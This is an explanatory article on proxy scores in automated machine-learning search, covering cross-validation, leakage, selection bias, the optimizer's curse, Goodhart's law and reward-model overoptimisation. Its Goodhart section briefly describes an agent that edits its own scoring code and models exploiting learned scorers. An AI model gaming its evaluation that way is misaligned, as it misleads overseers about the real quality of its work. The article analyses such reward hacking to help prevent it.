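# Proxy scores for automated search when the test data is hidden

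## The search loop, the hidden test and cross-validation

Automated search builds a model, program or prompt by trying many versions and keeping those that score best. Each version is a *candidate*, and the rule that scores it is the *fitness function*. Ideally the fitness function would measure the quality people want in the finished product, which is the *ground truth*. Often this measurement is unavailable during the search, so the search ranks candidates by a substitute, called a *proxy*. Statisticians have studied proxies for decades as part of model selection, and the same problem now arises when language models write and test the candidates themselves. The main practical questions are how to compute a proxy, how much quality a search loses by relying on one, and when a higher proxy score stops indicating a better candidate.

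Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, hides the test data from entrants. The organiser of a competition publishes one set of examples with labels and a second set without them. Entrants submit predictions for the second set, and the organiser marks them against labels that only the organiser can see. The second set and its labels form the *hidden test set*. MLE-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, consists of 75 tasks taken from Kaggle. An agent here is a program in which a language model writes code, runs it and reacts to the output. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested several agents on 22 of the tasks. Each agent had 24 hours, one graphics processor and a limit of four hours on any single run of its code. It won a bronze, silver or gold medal if its final predictions passed thresholds set for the task. The agent never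 learns during the 24 hours how a candidate would score on the hidden labels, so it has to build its own test from the labelled training data.

### The loop

Toledo and colleagues took the agent AIDE as their baseline. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a tree search over Python scripts. A language model writes a complete script that trains a model and computes a validation score. The system runs the script and stores it with its score as a node in a tree, linked to the script it came from. A fixed rule selects the next node to work on, the language model modifies that script, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. AIDE then returns the script with the highest score in the tree.

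Under the selection rule, if the tree holds fewer first drafts than planned, the model writes a new one from scratch. If a script has crashed and still has repair attempts left, the model debugs it. Otherwise the model improves the best working script. It may make only one "atomic" change, such as a different optimiser or an added regularisation term, so that the effect of the change shows directly in the score. The prompt contains a summary of past attempts with their scores, rather than the whole history, and a short preview of the data, such as the number of rows and the column names.

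Toledo and colleagues generalise this design into a definition with five parts:

- The *fitness function* maps each candidate to a number between 0 and 1 that estimates its quality.
- The *selection policy* picks the existing candidates on which to work.
- The *operators* turn one or more existing candidates into a new one. Drafting, debugging and improving are operators, and so is a crossover that combines two scripts.
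- The *operator policy* decides which operator to apply to the selected candidates.
- The *termination rule* stops the search when the budget is gone, progress stalls or a score passes a threshold.

They add to the first item that true fitness is "typically not available", so the function is often a proxy. In their version of AIDE, a script's fitness is its mean score in five-fold cross-validation, explained below. Selection is greedy, meaning the script with the highest fitness gets the next improvement, except that crashed scripts go to repair.

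Each script contains its own scoring code, and a separate language model reads the printed output and extracts the validation score. The search can therefore change the fitness function as well as the solution, and two candidates in one tree may score differently because they split or preprocess the data differently. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a different agent in which a script's score also depends on everything the script does, including how it divides the data into training and validation parts.

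### Three jobs for one score

A score can have three uses in such a system: choosing which candidate to modify next, choosing which candidate to submit, and measuring how good the submitted candidate is. In AIDE, the validation score serves the first two purposes and the hidden test serves the third.

A proxy score can guide the search, choose the final script and estimate that script's test score, and each use tolerates different errors. If the proxy overrates every candidate by exactly three points, the search takes the same path and submits the same script as it would with a perfect score, and only the reported score is wrong. If the proxy is right on average but off by a few points at random for each candidate, it gives a fair estimate for one script fixed in advance but is a poor way to choose among fifty scripts that lie within two points of each other. The top-scoring script's proxy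 score will also tend to be too high, which is called selection bias. The search can still back out of a weak branch, but a bad final choice goes uncorrected because nobody revisits it.

The usual safeguard is to use separate data for each purpose. *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial by Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), describes the standard split. Training data are for fitting the model's parameters, validation data are for choices such as the architecture or when to stop training, and test data are only for evaluating the finished procedure. By the tutorial's definition, any subset used to decide when to stop training is development data, whatever it is called. Jiang and colleagues followed this scheme when they evaluated AIDE on Kaggle tasks. They split each competition's public training data into a portion for the agent and a holdout test set, and gave the agent the test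 inputs without the labels. AIDE then split its own portion again to score its scripts.

Competitions withhold the labels on purpose, but ground truth can be missing for other reasons, and the reason affects which proxy makes sense. Sometimes the measurement is possible but takes too many resources to repeat for every candidate, as when judging a training method properly would mean training a very large model. The search then needs a less demanding test that predicts the result of the full one. Sometimes the outcome hasn't happened yet. A model that uses a nine-year-old's records to predict how the child will fare at fifteen can't be scored for six years, so its builders use data from older children whose outcomes are already recorded. Sometimes no correct labels exist, and the search has to rely on signals such as how well a model's outputs agree with one another. When the labels are only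 withheld, the searcher usually has other labelled examples of the same kind, and cross-validation and related methods use them to score candidates.

### Holdout and k-fold cross-validation

The single holdout requires the least computation, with one training run per candidate. The searcher sets aside part of the labelled data, trains the candidate on the rest, and averages its score over the part set aside. Lei (2017), in *Cross-Validation with Confidence*, separates two sources of error in this average. The training portion may happen to help or hurt the candidate, which Lei calls estimation uncertainty. The validation portion is a finite sample, so the average over it differs from the average over all future cases, which Lei calls validation uncertainty.

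With little data, both are large. Baygin and colleagues built a teaching example with 120 observations, 20 of them positive. A 15 percent holdout contains 18 observations, on average three of them positive. Over 20 random holdouts, accuracy ranged from 77.8 to 94.4 percent. A lucky split could contain only one positive and still give 17 of 18 correct predictions, which is almost no evidence that the model can detect positives.

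In k-fold cross-validation every example takes a turn at validation. The procedure divides the labelled data into K equal parts, the folds. It trains the candidate on all folds but one, scores it on the fold left out, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. The proxy is the mean of the K fold scores:

CV score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

K-fold cross-validation requires K training runs per candidate, and K is commonly five or ten. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes each example its own fold, so it needs as many training runs as there are examples. In the constructed data of Baygin and colleagues, repeated five-fold cross-validation with the same class proportions in each fold gave about the same average accuracy as the random holdouts, but its results had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the holdouts.

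Suppose a candidate's five folds give accuracies of 0.80, 0.84, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.81. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.0020. Dividing by four gives a variance of 0.0005, so the standard deviation is about 0.022. Dividing that by the square root of five gives a standard error of 0.01. The candidate's accuracy therefore appears to lie between 0.79 and 0.83.

That standard error is naive because the last division assumes five independent measurements. With five folds, the measurements are not independent, since any two training sets share three of their four folds and every example that tests one model has helped to train the other four. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, studied the version of the formula that uses the errors on individual examples, which also assumes independence. In one of their simulations, with 90 observations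 and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10 percent of the time missed it 31 percent of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. If that factor carried over to the example above, the standard error would be 0.016. There is no reason to expect exactly that factor elsewhere, and there is no simple correction. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation permits no unbiased estimate of its own variance.

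Overlapping training sets invalidate the naive variance formula, but O'Connell and Speiser (2026) show in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that the overlap need not make the cross-validation estimate itself noisier, and that using fewer folds need not help. They write the variance of the estimate in terms of the weight each observation carries as a test case and as a training case. In k-fold cross-validation these weights are equal for all observations, and the leading term of the variance does not depend on the number of folds. Under some further conditions on the model, leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any choice of k, even though its training sets overlap the most.

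O'Connell and Speiser's analysis also shows that repeating cross-validation with fresh random folds does not measure the full uncertainty in a score, although researchers often quote the spread of the results as if it did. The total variance comes partly from the sample of data and partly from the random assignment to folds. Repetition on one dataset measures only the assignment part, which vanishes at leading order for k-fold cross-validation. A candidate can therefore score 0.81 in twenty reshuffles and still have a true accuracy of 0.78.

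In a search, the difference between candidates' scores matters more than either score alone. Suppose the *incumbent*, the candidate with the best proxy score so far, scores 0.810, and a one-line change raises the score to 0.815. The difference is half a naive standard error. It is more reliable than that suggests if both candidates were scored on the same folds, because a hard fold lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. Bates and colleagues cite results that comparing two models is, in some sense, statistically easier than estimating the error of one. An agent does not reliably get this benefit if each of its scripts makes its own split.

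Even with identical folds, some mistakes are unavoidable. Lei gives a simple example in which the data are pure noise around zero. One model always predicts zero, which is correct, and the other predicts the average of its training data, which is always slightly off. The worse model gets the better validation score whenever m² − 2me is negative, where m is the training average and e is the average noise in the validation data. With normally distributed noise and an 80/20 split, this happens about 42 percent of the time, however large the dataset. Lei notes that using more folds does not fix this, because the error comes from the validation data. Near-ties like this one produce frequent errors, but the errors do little harm. Here the worse model is worse by only m², which shrinks as the data grow.

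Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression, the mean cross-validation score estimates the average error of the models that the same procedure would produce from other training sets of the same kind, rather than the error of the fitted model itself. For a given set of inputs, the score is statistically independent of the fitted model's actual error. The score therefore suits a search over scripts, which are procedures, better than it suits a report on one particular submission. Sample size causes a smaller mismatch. In five-fold cross-validation each model trains on 80 percent of the data, so the score tends to be slightly pessimistic about a final model that trains on all of it.

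### Splits that imitate the hidden test

The hidden test is often not a random sample from the same pool as the training data, although we have so far treated all examples as interchangeable. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed dataset of brain recordings: 30 people, with 20 short segments from each. The classifier reaches 97.0 percent accuracy when the segments are assigned to folds at random, but 71.0 percent when each person's segments are kept in the same fold. With random folds, segments from the same person appear in both the training and validation data, so the model can score higher by recognising the person. The numbers are invented for teaching, so they show the mechanism but not how large the effect usually is.

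Which figure is right depends on the hidden test. If it contains new people, the grouped split is appropriate and the random split tests an easier task. If it contains later recordings from the same people, as it would for a device that adapts to its owner, training on a person's earlier recordings is legitimate. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) states more generally that the cross-validation estimate can be biased when the correlation between the real test examples and the training data differs from the correlation between a held-out fold and the other folds. Adding more folds or repetitions does not remove this bias.

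Correlation among rows from the same person also reduces the effective sample size. A standard approximation divides the number of rows by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of rows per person and r is the correlation among them. For 600 segments, with 20 per person and a correlation of 0.6, the divisor is 12.4 and the effective sample size is about 48. A search that treats all 600 segments as independent will give far too much weight to small differences.

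If the hidden test comes from a later period than the training data, random folds let a candidate train on later data and predict earlier data. The usual solution is a walk-forward split. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) describes two forms, both of which sort the data by date and cut them into consecutive windows. In the expanding form, the model trains on the first window and predicts the second, then trains on the first two and predicts the third, and so on. In the sliding form, the training window has a fixed length, twice that of the test window, and drops old data as it moves forward. The expanding form makes sense as long as old data stay informative, but drifting conditions favor the sliding form.

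An agent has to work out from the task description and the data which of these splits applies. Jiang and colleagues list the choice of a validation split among the decisions that AIDE's data preview informs. If the agent chooses the wrong split, the search may run without errors and still favour scripts that recognise patients.

### Leakage

Even when the right units are split, information about the held-out data can reach training by another route, which practitioners call leakage. The classic route is preprocessing. Suppose a dataset has 60 examples with random labels and 10,000 features of pure noise. A few features will match the labels by luck. If the analyst picks the best-matching features using all 60 examples and only then runs cross-validation, the held-out labels have already influenced which features were chosen. In the constructed example of Baygin and colleagues, that order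 yields 93.3 percent accuracy on labels that nothing can predict. Picking the features afresh inside each training fold lowers accuracy to 51.7 percent, which is chance level.

Milder forms of leakage don't involve labels. A script that rescales each column by its overall mean and spread, or fills in missing values from the whole table, also uses the held-out rows. This may make little difference in a large, uniform dataset, but a pipeline must still learn only from the current training portion.

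Nam and colleagues found that scripts written by language models break this rule, for instance by using statistics of the test sample to fill in missing values. Their agent therefore passes every script through a checker before running it. The checker extracts the preprocessing block, asks a language model whether it leaks, and replaces it with a corrected version if so. This check matters more in a search than in a single analysis. The ranking may not change if a leak inflates every candidate's score equally, but if only one script in fifty leaks, that script is likely to score highest and become the incumbent from which all later scripts are derived.

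Leakage usually inflates scores, but one form of it in leave-one-out cross-validation lowers them. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) describe it in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Holding out a positive example slightly lowers the average label of the training set, and holding out a negative one slightly raises it, so the average reveals the held-out label. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative, computed over the pooled predictions from all folds. A dummy model that outputs the negative of the average training label achieved a perfect AUC of 1 on random data. Ordinary models' predictions tend towards the training average, which lowers their scores. Logistic regression averaged 0.23 on random data, where chance is 0.5.

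This bias lowers some candidates' scores more than others, so it distorts the search as well as the reported results. Scores fall most for strongly regularised models, the ones pulled hardest towards the average, so the search favours weaker regularisation than it should. Austin and colleagues remove the bias by dropping one random example from each training set, chosen from the class opposite to that of the held-out example. This raised the median AUC of logistic regression across 49 public datasets from 0.74 to 0.81.

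### Nested cross-validation

Once cross-validation has picked a winner from many candidates, the winner's score is no longer a fair estimate of its performance. Nested cross-validation separates selection from evaluation by running the whole selection inside a second loop. The outer loop divides the data into folds and sets one aside. An inner cross-validation on the remaining data scores all the candidates and picks one. The procedure retrains that candidate on all the remaining data and scores it once on the held-out fold. It repeats the selection from scratch for each outer fold and may pick a different winner each time. The average score over the outer folds estimates how well the whole search and selection procedure performs.

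Nested cross-validation takes more computation. With K outer folds, L inner folds and C candidates, the inner searches take K × L × C training runs (*RobustModelMaker*, 2026). Retraining the winner from each outer fold adds K more. The table compares the procedures for a search over 100 candidates with 1,000 labelled examples.

| Procedure | Training runs for C candidates | With C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
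| Single holdout | C | 100 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 5 × C | 500 |
| 10-fold cross-validation | 10 × C | 1,000 |
| Leave-one-out | 1,000 × C | 100,000 |
| Nested, 5 outer and 5 inner folds | 5 × (5 × C + 1) | 2,505 |

These counts assume a list of candidates fixed in advance. In an agent's search each script depends on the scores of earlier ones, so an honest nested estimate would have to rerun the entire search in every outer fold. Five outer folds would turn one 24-hour search into five. In a benchmark the hidden test set takes the place of the outer loop, at the cost of resting the verdict on a single split. (Bates and colleagues also use the name "nested cross-validation" for a method of their own. It serves to widen confidence intervals and has nothing to do with choosing candidates.)

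In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure on an unusually large scale. Their data come from the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. They used survey answers from birth to age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, from school suspensions to household income. Each candidate pipeline combined one of two ways to scale the features, one of ten ways to select them and one of 17 types of model, which makes 340 combinations. Different hyperparameter settings (options the analyst fixes before training) brought the number of candidates to 15,160 per outcome, which by the formula above means 379,005 training runs for each outcome.

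Cantrell and colleagues used five outer and five inner folds on data from 2,121 families. Each outer training set held up to 1,697 families. Within it, they trained each candidate pipeline on up to 1,357 families at a time and scored it on the rest. They then retrained the pipeline with the best inner score on the whole outer training set and tested it once on the outer fold. To prevent leakage, they repeated the feature selection inside every training set of both loops. They filled in missing values once per outer training set, before making the inner folds, so the inner scores may have been very slightly contaminated, but the outer scores were not.

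The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than guessing the training average. The median over the outcomes was 0.03. A comparison with a benchmark, a regression on a single feature, is more informative about the use of proxies. The candidates included both this benchmark and a dummy model that always guesses the average, so the inner loop could have chosen either whenever it was best. Yet for 31 percent of the outcomes, the benchmark did better on the outer folds than the pipelines the inner loop had picked. Cantrell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of selecting a pipeline with so little data. Many of these shortfalls were probably noise, since the median difference between the selected pipelines and the benchmark was only 0.01 in the pipelines' favour, but some were not small. For the question whether a youth's friends had tried certain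 drugs, the selected pipelines scored −1.01, far worse than guessing the average, and the benchmark scored −0.03.

Nested cross-validation accounts only for choices made inside its loops. Outside those loops, the researchers had chosen the two scaling methods and widened the hyperparameter ranges after looking at results for about 50 outcomes on the same 2,121 families. To guard against overfitting through such decisions, they kept the other half of the sample, also 2,121 families, out of the project. They plan to run the finished procedure on it once, after peer review.

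## Theory: why the winning score is too high

Cross-validation can estimate every candidate in a search fairly and still overrate the winner. To see why, write each candidate's proxy score as a sum:

score = true quality + error

Even if the errors average zero, lucky errors are more common among winners than among candidates in general, because a candidate can come first by being good, by having a lucky error, or both. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, also treat a score as true performance plus an error. They distinguish selection bias from picking a candidate that is not the best available, which they call overfitting in model selection.

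### The best of N candidates

Both effects have simple formulas if quality and error are normally distributed and independent, with the same error variance for every candidate. The central quantity is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality:

λ = var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calls λ the reliability of the score. It is also the share of an apparent lead that is real, so a candidate that scores 3 points above the pool average is, on average, 3λ points better than the pool. This is because the slope in an ordinary regression of quality on score is their covariance divided by the variance of the score, and the covariance equals var(quality) because the error is unrelated to quality.

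The best of N scores lies, on average, m standard deviations above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. Therefore:

- apparent lead of the winner = m × √(var(quality) + var(error))
- real lead of the winner = λ × apparent lead
- selection bias = (1 − λ) × apparent lead

If 100 candidates have true accuracies that average 80 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each is scored on 1,000 validation examples, the sampling error of each score is about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 points. The variance of the scores is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, so their standard deviation is 1.61 points, and the winner scores 2.51 × 1.61 = 4.0 points above average. Only 1/2.6 of that lead, or 38 percent, comes from higher true accuracy. The winner's score is therefore 84.0 percent, while its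 true accuracy is about 81.6 percent.

*Oracle selection* means choosing by true quality or by the hidden test score, which is possible only in an experiment. Here it would find a candidate 2.5 points above average, so selecting by the proxy achieves 62 percent of the possible gain. That fraction is √λ, the correlation between proxy score and quality, and in this model it does not depend on N.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, sets out several measures of the damage, which differ here. The winner's score exceeds its own quality by 2.5 points and the quality of the truly best candidate by 1.5 points. The regret, which is the quality lost by not choosing the best candidate, is 0.95 points. Regret depends only on which candidate the search picked, not on its score, so it is the measure that matters to someone who will submit the winner to a hidden test. The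 2.5-point gap matters to someone who publishes the validation score.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates, with leads in percentage points.

| Candidates | Apparent lead | Real lead | Lead under oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.48 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 4.04 | 1.56 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.23 | 2.01 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 6.21 | 2.39 | 3.85 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates raises the winning score by 1.2 points and the winner's quality by 0.45. Keeping 100 candidates and scoring them on 10,000 examples would improve the winner's quality more, raising λ to 0.86 and the real lead to 2.33 points. Either option takes a million predictions, but new labelled examples are usually harder to obtain than new candidates.

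### Errors that candidates share

In the example, each candidate had a separate error. If all candidates are scored on the same validation set, they share part of the error. That part cancels when they are compared, as it does with shared folds, so only the part that differs between candidates can change the winner.

The size of that part depends on how often candidates disagree. Suppose two equally accurate candidates differ on 10 percent of the 1,000 validation examples, with one right and the other wrong on each. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.10 / 1,000), or 1.0 point. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on 32 percent of the examples, and the standard deviation would be 1.8 points. Compared with unrelated mistakes, 10 percent disagreement lowers the unshared error per candidate from 1.26 to 0.71 points, raises λ from 0.38 to 0.67,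 and increases the real lead of the best of 100 from 1.6 to 2.0 points.

An unbiased proxy is not always the best one for a search. Piironen and Vehtari point out that a perfect selection criterion only has to put the candidates in the right order. A score that misjudges most candidates by a similar amount but varies little between datasets can therefore choose better than a score that is right on average but noisy.

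Averaging several scorers helps only if they make different mistakes. Arbuzov analyses a leaderboard of 20 equally good models scored by a jury of language models, where each judge has its own bias for or against each candidate, plus random noise. With one judge, the winning score is too high by 2.09 units on a log-odds scale. Ten judges reduce this to 0.66 if their biases are unrelated, but only to 1.07 if the biases correlate at 0.9. At that correlation, no number of judges reduces it below 0.89. Averaging preserves any error the judges share about a particular candidate, and such an error can change the ranking, unlike one that affects all candidates equally.

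### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts found the same problem in consultants' estimates. If a client asks for the value of several investments and chooses the one with the highest estimate, that investment will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

The result does not need normal distributions or independent errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in two steps. Let W be the candidate with the highest score and B the candidate with the highest true quality. Then

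score(W) − quality(W) ≥ score(W) − quality(B) ≥ score(B) − quality(B)

The left inequality holds because B is at least as good as W, and the right one because W has the highest score. The last expression is B's error, which averages zero because the choice of B does not depend on the scores. The average overstatement of the winner is therefore zero or more.

The expected disappointment depends on how many alternatives there are and how far apart their true values are. If all the true values are equal, it is 0.56 standard deviations of the estimates for two alternatives, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks more slowly as the true values move apart than the original paper suggested. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced a column of simulated figures that were too low. For three alternatives spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment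 is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. With a spacing of two standard deviations, the decision maker picks the right alternative 92 percent of the time but should still expect a disappointment of 0.21.

### Shrinking the winning score

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy. The decision maker combines each estimate with a prior belief about how the alternatives vary and chooses by the resulting average. If the prior is right, the expected disappointment is zero. In the normal model, combining the two means multiplying each candidate's lead by λ, so the score of 84.0 in the example becomes an estimate of 81.6.

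Ben-Haim objects that the decision maker needs a source for these probability distributions. If the search has many candidates, the decision maker can estimate part of what they need from its log. In the example, the scores have a variance of 2.6, and subtracting the known sampling variance of 1.6 leaves 1.0 for the variance of true quality. (If the candidates share a validation set, only the unshared sampling variance should be subtracted.) The subtraction works as long as sampling is the only source of error.

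Shrinking all leads by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, but shrinking noisier scores more can. Suppose one script scores 83 percent on 1,000 examples and another scores 84 percent on a validation set of 200 that it made itself. λ is 0.38 for the larger set and 0.11 for the smaller, which gives estimates of 81.2 and 80.4 percent. A search that ranks by raw scores prefers the second script, and over many candidates it will favour scripts that measure their own performance imprecisely. Arbuzov calculates the effect for ten bidders who value the same item and differ only in the size of their errors, which range from 0.2 to 1.1. The most precise bidder has the highest estimate in 0.85 percent of contests, and the noisiest in 20.5 percent.

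### When more search does harm

When the terms are normal and independent and the noise is equal, the real lead is a fixed share of a number that always grows with N. Searching harder may then waste effort, but it does not make the winner worse on average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines other distributions. In one of its models, selection keeps only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises without limit. The paper proves two contrasting results for errors that are independent of quality. The first is that the expected quality of the survivors also rises without limit if quality has no upper bound and extreme errors become rare fast enough. "Fast enough" means that the chance of an error exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of it exceeding t, goes to zero as t grows. Normal errors meet this condition.

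The opposite happens with heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Under slightly stronger conditions, including a much lighter tail for quality than for error, the expected quality of the survivors returns to the average of the whole pool, at which point selecting on the score achieves nothing. This is because a very high score is then more likely to come from a single enormous error, which carries no information about quality, than from a good candidate with a fairly lucky error, as it most probably would with normal terms.

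Both theorems describe a limit and do not establish what happens at N = 50. Quality may rise for a long time before it falls. An accuracy also cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. Kwa and colleagues call a bounded score heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

Rare broken candidates produce the same behaviour. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 has a bug that gives it a perfect validation score. The search will choose such a candidate whenever it generates one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. The next table adds this bug to the earlier example. In one case the bug is unrelated to quality, so a broken candidate is as good as the average one. In the other, the bug also lowers the candidate's true accuracy to 30 points below average.

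| Candidates | Chance that a broken one wins | Real lead, broken ones average | Real lead, broken ones 30 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.41 | −1.45 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.74 | −18.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 | −30.0 |

If broken candidates are average, the best number to try is about 130, and trying more gradually erases the gain. If they are bad, the best number is about ten, and the winner of a search over 100 is on average worse than a candidate picked at random. In both cases, the winning score keeps rising as more candidates are tried. A perfect score would make most people suspicious, but a bug that adds 10 points to an accuracy of 80 percent would win just as reliably and attract less attention.

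Even without heavy tails or bugs, selection can stop finding excellent candidates if the size of the error depends on quality. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. Candidates within one unit of the average get normal errors with variance 4, and all others get no error at all. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. Yet a score above 5 comes from a mediocre candidate thousands of times more often than from an excellent one, because a quality above 5 is so much rarer than an error of that size. As the threshold rises, the expected quality of the survivors approaches 1, the upper edge of the mediocre group, instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but within the mediocre group the better candidates need less luck to pass, so they come to dominate.)

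A search can also reach worse candidates as it proceeds. Piironen and Vehtari simulated data with 100 input variables, of which 15 affected the outcome. Starting from an empty model, the search repeatedly added the variable that most improved the ten-fold cross-validation score. Across 50 simulated datasets of 100 observations each, the chosen models predicted new data about as badly as the empty model, or worse. With 400 observations, the method performed reasonably. The simple formula for the best of N assumes a fixed pool, but here each useless variable the search accepted led it to more complicated models that scored well in cross-validation but predicted poorly.

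### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its usefulness once people aim at it. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four forms, which help show how much of it the arithmetic above covers.

The *regressional* form is selection bias, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error that raises the score. It appears with any imperfect proxy, even an unbiased one, and the formula for λ describes it.

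In the *extremal* form, the proxy tracks quality over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A scorer trained on typical examples is prone to this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a language model towards outputs that were scarce in the scorer's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. An estimate of λ from ordinary candidates would not reveal the problem.

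The *causal* form arises when a proxy is correlated with quality but does not cause it. Scripts that train for longer may be more accurate on average, but a search that rewards running time can raise running time by adding idle loops, which do not improve accuracy.

The *adversarial* form requires another party with its own aims, who learns what the proxy is and acts to score well on it. A competition entrant or an agent that can edit its own scoring code might do this, and the higher score may not reflect higher quality. Unlike random error, this error grows with the ability of whoever produces the candidates.

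### Overoptimisation curves

To measure how quality changes as optimisation increases, experimenters need a ground truth they can consult at will. Gao, Schulman and Hilton built an artificial one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then optimise the language model to score well on it. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, and recorded the gold score as they optimised against the proxies.

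They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the best score, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N with natural logarithms. This gives 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed

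- d(α − βd) for the best of N
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall, while the proxy score goes on rising. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but showed a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Penalising the divergence during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score attainable at a given divergence, without a measurable improvement in the gold score.

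The normal model explains the rising part. The expected maximum of N normal draws grows roughly like √(2 log N), and d grows roughly like √(log N), so the real lead is roughly linear in d. As Arbuzov notes, normal errors cannot produce the fall. Heavy-tailed errors could, so Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They therefore suspect that the fall occurs because error and quality are dependent, since features that inflate the reward may also make a response worse. They add that the proxies of Gao and colleagues may have had heavier tails than the open models.

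Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these results, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Optimising without an explicit proxy score therefore did not prevent overoptimisation.

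Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data for the proxy but found no clean law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides one. If M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K). Part of the proof is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The optimiser can therefore do no better on average than the best of those 2M responses, and if quality is normally distributed, this maximum grows only like √log(2M). Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by about 11 percent if all the responses are relevant to the task.

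They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation. They advise letting K grow with log M, because more divergence than that brings no further guaranteed gain and risks a decline. In best-of-N selection, K is close to log N, so the number of candidates worth trying grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data used to train the proxy.

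*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) qualifies the warning about heavy tails. On problems with checkable answers, best-of-N selection can keep improving under heavy-tailed rewards if correct answers dominate the highest scores. This is consistent with the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, which assumes that error has a much heavier tail than quality. A heavy tail in the scores is therefore not by itself a reason to stop a search, because the candidates in the tail may be excellent.

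All these curves come from learned scorers or preference data. A validation set with correct labels has no learned blind spots, and if the scoring code is sound and the split matches the hidden test, most of its error is sampling noise. A search that uses such a set should still show the flattening seen in these curves, but expecting the fall as well would require evidence.

### The unknown distribution of errors

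Predicting how a real search will behave requires knowing how its errors are distributed, and the scores alone do not determine this. A pool of candidates that vary widely in quality, scored with small errors, can produce the same list of scores as a pool of equally good candidates scored with large errors. Sampling theory gives the variance due to a finite validation set, but not the errors due to leakage, a mismatched split or a faulty metric. Arbuzov similarly points out that cases with known answers can reveal an error shared by all the judges in a jury of language models, which their scores alone cannot. The equivalent in a search is to score some of the candidates on hidden labels as well.

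A random sample of candidates would still reveal little about rare failures. If one candidate in 1,000 has a bug, a sample of 100 will miss it 90 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, one would have to check about 3,000 candidates and find no failures. Checking the highest-scoring candidates is more efficient, because faults that raise scores will be concentrated among them.

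The value of N is uncertain too. When an agent modifies its best script a hundred times, many of the scripts are near copies with nearly the same quality and error, so they amount to fewer than a hundred independent draws. But the agent also writes each new script in response to earlier scores on the same validation data, and this adaptive reuse can produce more bias than testing a list of candidates fixed in advance.

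## Theory and tests of reusing one validation set many times

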